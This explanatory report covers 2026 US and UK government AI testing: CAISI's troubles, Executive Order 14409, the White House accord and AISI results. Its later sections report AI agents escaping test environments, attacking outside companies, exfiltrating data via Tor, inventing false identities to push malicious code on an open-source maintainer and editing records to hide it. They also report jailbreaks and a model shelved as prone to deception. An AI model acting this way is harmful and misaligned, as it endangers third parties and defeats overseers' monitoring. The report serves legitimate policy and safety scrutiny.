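The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026. The United States produces most of the world's leading models but spends far less than Britain on this kind of testing. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tests doesn't seem to regard it as a threat.

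The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left after four days, reportedly forced out. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over and resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports an official's explanation that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. But the May announcement of the new agreements called Fall the director and did not describe his appointment as temporary.

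Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the centre's acting head. Commerce officials said in July that they expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still didn't have one in early November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so the centre has lacked a full-time leader to argue for its budget or defend an unwelcome finding.

### The missing evaluations

The centre still publishes guidance, so the Associated Press's report that it had stopped publishing its research is slightly too broad. In October it joined the National Security Agency and other bodies in advising organisations on how to handle AI incidents, as NSA (2026) announced. On 24 November it put out a draft on how to measure the uplift that models give people. The public can comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

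Evaluations of particular models seem to have stopped. In late November the newest one featured on the centre's page was an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had ended.

Fall's departure may have left nobody with the time or authority to approve them. Secrecy could also be the reason, since Executive Order 14409 sets a classified threshold for models' hacking abilities and a detailed public report might reveal that threshold. Or somebody higher up may not have wanted the results known. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

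The public may have lost less information about American models than the halt suggests. The two 2026 assessments that NIST has featured most prominently, of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cover Chinese models with published weights, which anyone can test. CAISI seems to have kept most of its results on unreleased American models private even before it stopped publishing in the summer.

### Closer to the White House

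The centre still formally belongs to NIST and the Commerce Department, but the White House has been taking a larger part in running it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information on 12 October, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director.

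A White House official blamed this on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, but a senior Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre. That would have been around April, when the centre changed directors.

In November the Associated Press cited two anonymous former government officials who said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The plan to move people may have changed by then, or this may have been a first step towards it.

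In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. On 23 November DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would also run the national cyber director's office until the Senate confirms a permanent head. If the October plan still applies, some of the centre's senior staff now answer partly to Clayton through that office, which asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from AISI.

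The centre never had much formal independence, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will, and Kelly had come straight from Biden's staff. The bigger change is that White House offices may now be able to direct the centre's staff without going through the department. An informal reporting line also makes it hard to tell later who asked for what.

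Critics worry that political appointees could alter the centre's findings on subjects as serious as biological weapons, or play them down to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in these institutions. Others think that being closer to Trump could give the tiny centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

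Britain's experience partly supports the optimists, since Downing Street's backing helped the 2023 taskforce to grow. But AISI also kept publishing awkward results, and closeness to a head of government is easier to defend when outsiders can read the findings. The American centre's model evaluations stopped appearing just as it moved closer to the White House.

The dates don't show that one caused the other. The halt came before the October plan, so the plan can't explain it. But Lutnick's reported invitation came before the halt, so White House officials could already have been involved.

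The best evidence of political interference would be leaked drafts showing that officials had removed a technical finding without a security reason. Resignations over such changes would also suggest interference. Outsiders could watch whether the centre publicises flaws in Chinese models but not similar flaws in American ones. They could also compare its reports with those of AISI, which tests some of the same systems. If AISI reported a serious weakness that the American centre must also have seen but never mentioned, the centre would need to explain the omission.

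On the other side, a larger budget and a permanent director with technical standing would suggest that White House attention was helping. A company delaying or changing a release because of the centre's warning would be stronger evidence. In early November the budget was still $10 million and the director's post was still vacant, so the promised benefits had not yet arrived. Congress is in the best position to find out more, since it controls the centre's funding and can ask to see its unpublished evaluations.

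## Why did Washington adopt early review of models in 2026, and how does it work?

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required developers to send the government their own safety test results before releasing a powerful new model, as Axios noted in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government the models themselves.

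Trump justified the repeal by arguing that regulation slows innovation. He had campaigned against Biden's order as "dangerous", according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. His argument was weak against the requirement to share test results, because a company that has already run its tests loses little by sending in the results, and Biden's order gave nobody the power to stop a release. The repeal left the government's testing institute and its voluntary agreements in place, so early testing continued, but senior officials showed little interest in it until April 2026.

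### Mythos

That month Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software extremely quickly. The company considered it too dangerous to release publicly and gave it only to selected partners. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) called it the first model to set off a panic. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities, so officials could no longer rely on one company's restraint.

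Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns, though she does not usually deal with AI policy, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Wiles helped to reopen contact with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted earlier in the year by declaring it a "supply chain risk". By the end of April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around that designation and use Anthropic's new models.

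The idea of testing models predates Mythos. Developers had been giving the Commerce Department's centre early access since 2024, and one of Axios's sources said that a plan for the Pentagon to test AI before governments used it was already being developed when Mythos appeared. The subject probably reached the cabinet because of Mythos. Trump's officials also had a different motive from Rishi Sunak, who in 2023 was responding to warnings about what future systems might do, including threats to human existence. Bessent was worried about a model that already existed and an industry he was responsible for, which helps to explain why the order that followed is almost entirely about hacking.

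Officials disagreed about how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be. Those responsible for economic and technology policy feared anything that might complicate the launch of new models, while national security officials feared a major cyberattack. The dispute delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The final text included something each side wanted.

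### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to set up a review process.

The order first required three departments to build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. The departments are the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cyber defence agency, CISA. They also set a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The director of NIST has only a consulting role in building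 the system, and the order does not mention NIST's own testing centre.

The order then describes three things that a developer may do:

1. It can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

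Because a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, the third step is meant to let defenders use it first and repair their systems before attackers get a comparable tool. In another section, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

In the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before its public release. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (AFP, in TechCentral.ie, 2026) incorrectly described them as running up to the public release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply. A full 30 days would be generous for this field, since AISI has sometimes had less than a week.

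The order has large gaps. It covers models only on the basis of their hacking ability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the system. Developers do not have to fix what the testers find, and they face no penalty for refusing to take part. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

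Trump may have had little choice but to keep the review voluntary. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a new law or an existing legal power, that the order invokes no such power, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reasonably points out that the order builds much of what a mandatory system would need, namely a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. In that respect the order went further than Biden, who had asked only for the companies' own results.

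### Officials step in before the rules are ready

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter imposing them. Fable 5 is the publicly available version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute. The controls barred only foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic withdrew them from Americans too, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Amazon had earlier raised concerns with Bessent about the safety of Anthropic's models.

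PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reported that the government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add guardrails to make Fable 5 harder to use for hacking.

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. OpenAI agreed and launched a limited preview on 26 June. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

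Until July, Anthropic chose its own early-access partners for Mythos, and OpenAI did the same for its cyber model, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. That month CNBC reported that both companies would now need government approval for their early-access lists, through a new programme called Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, so it is probably the one Trump's order told the Treasury to set up.

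The table adds a fourth case, the September request about AISI that interrupted Britain's access.

| When (2026) | Developer | What officials did | Legal basis | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export controls | Officials lifted the ban after Anthropic added guardrails |
| June | OpenAI | Asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners | None; a request | Officials approved a broad release on 8 July |
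| July | Anthropic and OpenAI | Reportedly began approving lists of early users | None announced | The White House denied that it approves releases |
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Asked them to keep new models from AISI | None; a request | The White House reversed its position in October |

### How voluntary is the system?

The White House denied to CNBC that it approves releases, and an official called participation "voluntary". This accurately describes the June order. The only formal legal power in the table is export control, which the Commerce Department had before the order.

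Critics on both left and right nevertheless call the result a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described it in June as "de facto involuntary licensing". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the Trump team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion.

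Their argument depends on what a company thinks would happen if it refused. OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's best products off the market. Lutnick, who signed that letter, then spoke to Sam Altman about GPT-5.6 in the week of its launch. Officials don't need to threaten a company in that position to get it to cooperate.

OpenAI's behaviour mostly supports this. Altman announced the limited launch as "bad news" and told staff it was not the company's "preferred long term model". But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so it might have agreed without that example. OpenAI also said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, whereas reporters wrote that the government had approved them.

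No developer is known to have refused a request, so the consequences of refusing are still unknown. They would probably be most severe for a company with many foreign customers, because the government has already shown that it can end those customers' access overnight. Although the system is legally voluntary, it is close to compulsory in practice for the few American companies whose models approach the threshold.

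An actual licensing system would treat companies better in one way, since an applicant can read the requirements and usually appeal against a refusal. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to satisfy the government. Responsibility was also unclear, so a company could hardly be sure whose approval it needed. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

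The informal approach also conflicts with Trump's other aims. In July 2025 he created a programme to sell American AI to allies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to his administration, told Axios that officials' willingness to cut off foreign access to the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed they no longer cared about the programme's strategy. David Sacks made a similar complaint after China's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. If anyone can soon download a comparable Chinese model, holding back an American one gives defenders only a little extra time.

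The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another president might have imposed them too, but it objects to the lack of published rules. Without them, it argues, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or delay a company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own. There is no evidence that either has happened, though outsiders would find it hard to tell.

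### A framework that companies had to memorise

Officials could have answered many of these complaints by publishing a framework. They completed one by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told reporters, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August they presented it to a group that reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. They still had not published it by mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*.

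Even the companies have had to rely on memory for the final text. According to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026), they had seen a draft and sent back edits, but the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting.

Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), citing people who attended the briefings, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". This definition seems to differ from the June order, which relies on a hacking threshold and does not exempt open models. Officials may intend both tests to apply, or may use the threshold to decide what counts as a national security risk.

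The exemption for open models probably reflects fear of falling behind China. Trump said shortly before the meeting that he did not want restrictions to leave the United States in second place. The exemption also has a practical reason, since the government can't choose the early users of a model that anybody can download. But nobody can recall an open model once its weights are published, so if early review is worth doing at all, it is worth doing before then. Officials seem to have seen this problem. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that they told companies at the same meeting they were considering extending the framework to open models.

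The exemption leaves closed developers with the whole burden. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, said that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, arguing that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to explain how it reviews models (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They warned in their letter that unaccountable control of such an important technology would probably damage public trust (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). A lawsuit against federal agencies had already begun, amid allegations that the secrecy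 could hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

There is also a commercial objection. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings, so the biggest companies know rules that their challengers don't. This matters less while open models are exempt, but it would matter a lot if officials extended the rules to developers that have never seen them. Secrecy may also defeat the framework's purpose, since people in the industry told Semafor that companies might not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

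The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible because, if it were public, developers could train their models around it and a hostile government could learn what American agencies consider dangerous. But officials could publish how long a review takes, who conducts it and how a hospital becomes a trusted partner without revealing any test questions.

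### Should the NSA set the threshold and apply it?

Mingyan Liu makes a more specific objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. A badly designed benchmark might miss a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one.

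The order leaves the NSA's role slightly unclear. Three departments build the benchmark together, and the order gives the NSA's director "such a determination" but does not specify whether that means setting the threshold, judging a particular model or both. Even on the narrowest reading, the agency helps write the test and has the final say on an important part of the system. The NSA also has its own interest in these models, because it spies on foreign computer networks and a model that finds unknown software flaws would be valuable for that work. The order restricts how the government can use its access, which could prevent the NSA from using models this way, but the details would be in the unpublished framework.

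Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government, since they work under contract to the Defense Department. They would at least give a second opinion from people who did not write the test, and this would take a modest amount of time and money.

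The administration generally answers such criticism by saying that participation is voluntary, which would make a mistaken designation fairly harmless. That answer has been less convincing since officials first restricted models in June.

### From rogue agents to the September accord

While officials were finishing the framework, AI agents caused a different kind of problem. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later OpenAI said the models had targeted three more companies. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. AISI reported its own incident in August.

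These incidents can't explain the June order, which came first, and the order was poorly suited to them. Trump's officials had designed a system to stop criminals and foreign states from misusing a finished model. The damage in July happened while developers were still testing the models, and nobody was misusing them. A government review that began 30 days before release could easily have come too late. The framework also lacked a process for companies to report such incidents publicly, Axios found.

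Pressure for another response grew in September. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Congressional elections were due on 3 November.

On 29 September Trump met technology executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The page-long text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies agreed that independent auditors would assess whether their systems work as intended. They also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (Reuters, *Trump,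 AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The accord fits the July incidents more closely than the June order does, because it concerns how companies control their models before anyone outside sees them. It is also weaker. Trump called it "morally binding", so nobody can enforce it in court. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed too, but called the accord only "a start". The text mentions future "laws or regulations", so the companies can't cite it as a promise that there would be none.

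The accord's signatories differ slightly from the companies that have testing agreements with the government. Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta signed but had no agreement as of May.

Trump had told reporters that he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. It is a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its most concrete result so far is a timetable, which the accord had lacked. After meeting the six companies, the White House published these commitments on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

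| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

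The dates make it possible to tell whether a company has kept its word, but most of the commitments are easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor in December before the auditor has examined anything, and the timetable sets no date for finishing an audit. Each company sets its own standards, so even a careless one could comply. Businesses also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets the standards for those audits and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The roadmap is the only one of the five commitments that a company has to announce.

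## What have government tests found, and what changed as a result?

Government institutes have published a lot about what frontier models can do, but only a little about flaws that companies then fixed. No public evidence shows that an institute's finding has stopped a launch. The table lists the tests with the fullest public record.

| Published | Model | Access | Main result | Known consequence |
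|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Before release | Publicly known tricks usually got past its refusals | None known |
| December 2024 | o1 | Before release | Solved 45% of a set of hacking exercises | None known |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Included versions without refusals | Security flaws and ways around safeguards | OpenAI made repairs |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | While Anthropic withheld it from the public | First model to complete a simulated attack on a company network | Supported Anthropic's warning |
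| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Before release, cyber filters off | Unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of simulations | None known |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyber safeguards off | Broke into a well-defended simulated network in all 12 runs | Britain's cyber agency told organisations to reassess their defences |

These tests are a small sample. AISI had tested more than 30 models by March 2026, but only about nine of its public reports concern named models. "None known" means only that nobody has announced a consequence, and both companies and institutes choose what they announce.

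The American centre has become more secretive. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). But the centre later published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, Kimi K3, so any such order probably covered only American models.

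### The first repairs

The results of the two joint British and American tests in 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. The o1 model solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. Both reports came out after the models had gone on sale.

In 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer for a user, for example by visiting websites and filling in forms. OpenAI wrote that September that, in some circumstances, an attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. It combined ordinary software flaws with a weakness in how AI agents follow instructions, so the testers needed to understand both. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

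AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining the classifiers that flag dangerous requests. Anthropic described similar work with both institutes. After one discovery, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards because fixing only that weakness would have left related ones open.

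This is good evidence that early access can make products safer. The companies voluntarily described specific faults and credited the people who found them. But the accounts all appeared in the same month and cover only two developers, and AISI's list of posts has no later title about a repair.

The repairs also didn't make the safeguards secure. AISI's red team still found some way past every system it examined. The time it needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Several hours would deter a casual user, but probably not a determined group.

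### From Mythos to Zero Energy

Most published results measure what a model can do, and the most striking ones concern hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic was also advertising its product, so officials had reason to want a second opinion, and AISI published one six days after the announcement.

Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that this suggested the advance was not limited to one company's models. In May the technology site Tech Jack Solutions gave a 60% success rate for Mythos on the company network but could not confirm it.

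The test supported Anthropic's warning, but Anthropic had already decided to restrict the model. The result was also limited, because The Last Ones simulates what AISI calls a small, weakly defended network, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. Mythos showed that it could find and follow a prepared path, but a real attacker often has to find one that the defenders don't know exists.

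AISI therefore built harder ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on computer security. The designers of the hardest range, Zero Energy, did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. They also worked out in advance how an attacker might approach the network and reviewed its security design, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

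On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken in without human help every time they completed a run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that summer, never succeeded.

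By the usual 95% standard, twelve successes in twelve attempts rule out a true success rate below about 78%. The model was also quick. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that the NCSC responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what someone might do after getting past those safeguards or stealing the model. It doesn't mean that any customer can break into a company this way. OpenAI's own tests had suggested similar abilities. Its *Path to Astra* based the "critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra on the model's success in finding and combining flaws in well-defended software.

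Zero Energy is now less useful as a test, because if a model succeeds every time, AISI can't use the range to measure how much better its successor is. AISI can still use it to compare companies, and expects to test other developers' models, but it will need a harder test to follow progress at the frontier.

### How fast are models improving?

The AI Security Institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. In late 2023, models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which are suited to someone with less than a year's experience. By the time of the report, they completed 50%. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience.

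The AI Security Institute also reported that models went from completing under 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to over 40%, and that they outperformed people with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The biology results are harder to interpret than the software ones because somebody still has to carry out the protocol in a laboratory.

The cyber figures are already out of date. In 2026 the institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. The doubling time was getting shorter, and the newest models had exceeded the earlier trend.

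The Trends Report also used outside data to estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by four to eight months. In its own cyber tests in July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The gap varies by task and model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking, although it had done well on an independent benchmark. A government that relied on a general ranking would have overestimated the threat from Kimi K3.

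Safeguards are much less useful once a model's weights are public. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models. It may have resisted jailbreaks better than other open Chinese models, but CAISI added that people who run an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

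The tests on Zero Energy used closed models with their safeguards removed, so they also give some idea of what open models may do later. GPT-6 Astra came out around the start of September 2026. If the gap of four to seven months holds, an open model with similar hacking ability could appear in the first months of 2027. This estimate is rough because a gap measured on one set of cyber tasks may not hold for a long attack on a well-defended network. It still gives companies a reason to improve their defences before the same ability becomes freely available.

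### The tests that reached real people

In late July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all, with the developers' cyber filters off and internet access available. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

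In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source project, meaning software whose code is public and open to contributions from strangers. The agent had researched the project's maintainers, and it created several false identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the change.

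AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant. The agents had tried deceiving people as one way to finish the exercise, though nobody had told them to.

On 28 July an alert showed data leaving one of AISI's systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, but AISI missed it for about three days because it had no system for watching these tests as they ran.

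AISI's mistakes contributed to the incident. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI also had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet, as the legal news service Out-Law reported. The institute had not thought such instructions necessary with earlier models.

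Out-Law also reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the developers' models were. That is hard to believe of AISI's incident, because the disclosure embarrassed the institute, and GitHub, the website where the agents had acted, confirmed that some of their actions broke its terms of service. AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

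The frequency of such behaviour is less certain. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each. Nine runs without such action are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, so these figures don't establish that the other models were safer. The Mythos rate is uncertain too, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

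### The pause and the restart

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised that, before resuming them, it would control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they ran, and redesign the tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made these changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing. AISI called this the first phase, with more work to come.

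GPT-6 Astra arrived during the pause, when AISI could not run its riskiest cyber tests. The institute instead used a safer method to check whether the model would repeat the summer's behaviour. Other language models simulated the computer systems and websites, so Astra could attempt an attack without reaching anything real. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attempted attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, described false identities and malicious code much like those in the July incident.

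Simulation prevents harm to outsiders but makes the result less certain. Astra may have behaved differently if it detected that the websites were fake, and AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such activity. The 29.2% figure is therefore best for comparing models under the same conditions. Customers can't use it to estimate how often the released product would attack someone.

### Can testing itself be dangerous?

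Testers who remove a model's safeguards, give it an attacker's tools and let it work alone for hours are running a more dangerous system than anything the developer sells. The danger grows as models improve, even if the test setup stays the same. AISI's decision to allow internet access may have been reasonable for the models of 2024, most of which would have got stuck long before they could deceive a stranger.

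Testers could cut off the internet altogether, but an agent might then fail because it couldn't download ordinary tools, and officials would underestimate the model. AISI's new controls are a compromise that seems right for tests of hacking ability, provided that the monitoring works on models good at avoiding detection. In July the agent's use of Tor exposed it, but a more careful agent might have gone undetected.

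AISI's description of the incident as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" is only half convincing. The finding was valuable, and the institute published it in unusual detail, but the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to look for deception. AISI has been auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, an admission that it might have missed some.

All this is a good argument for holding government testers to the standards they would expect of a company, but not for ending their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents that summer, and developers would keep running powerful agents internally even if every public institute closed. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* said the incident underscored the "lax state of safeguards" around testing agents.

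American agencies responded in October with voluntary guidance on securing test environments and preventing models from escaping. They also recommended independent testing. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the guidance the federal government's most detailed on the subject.

### Has a government test ever stopped a release?

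GPT-6 Astra is the most instructive case, because AISI had a worrying result before the launch and OpenAI still released the model. The release may not have been reckless, since OpenAI had filters for the behaviour AISI saw. The public record doesn't show what AISI told the company before the launch, or whether OpenAI strengthened anything in response.

OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On 28 September, the same day that AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra, the company confirmed that it would not release the new model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond its instructions.

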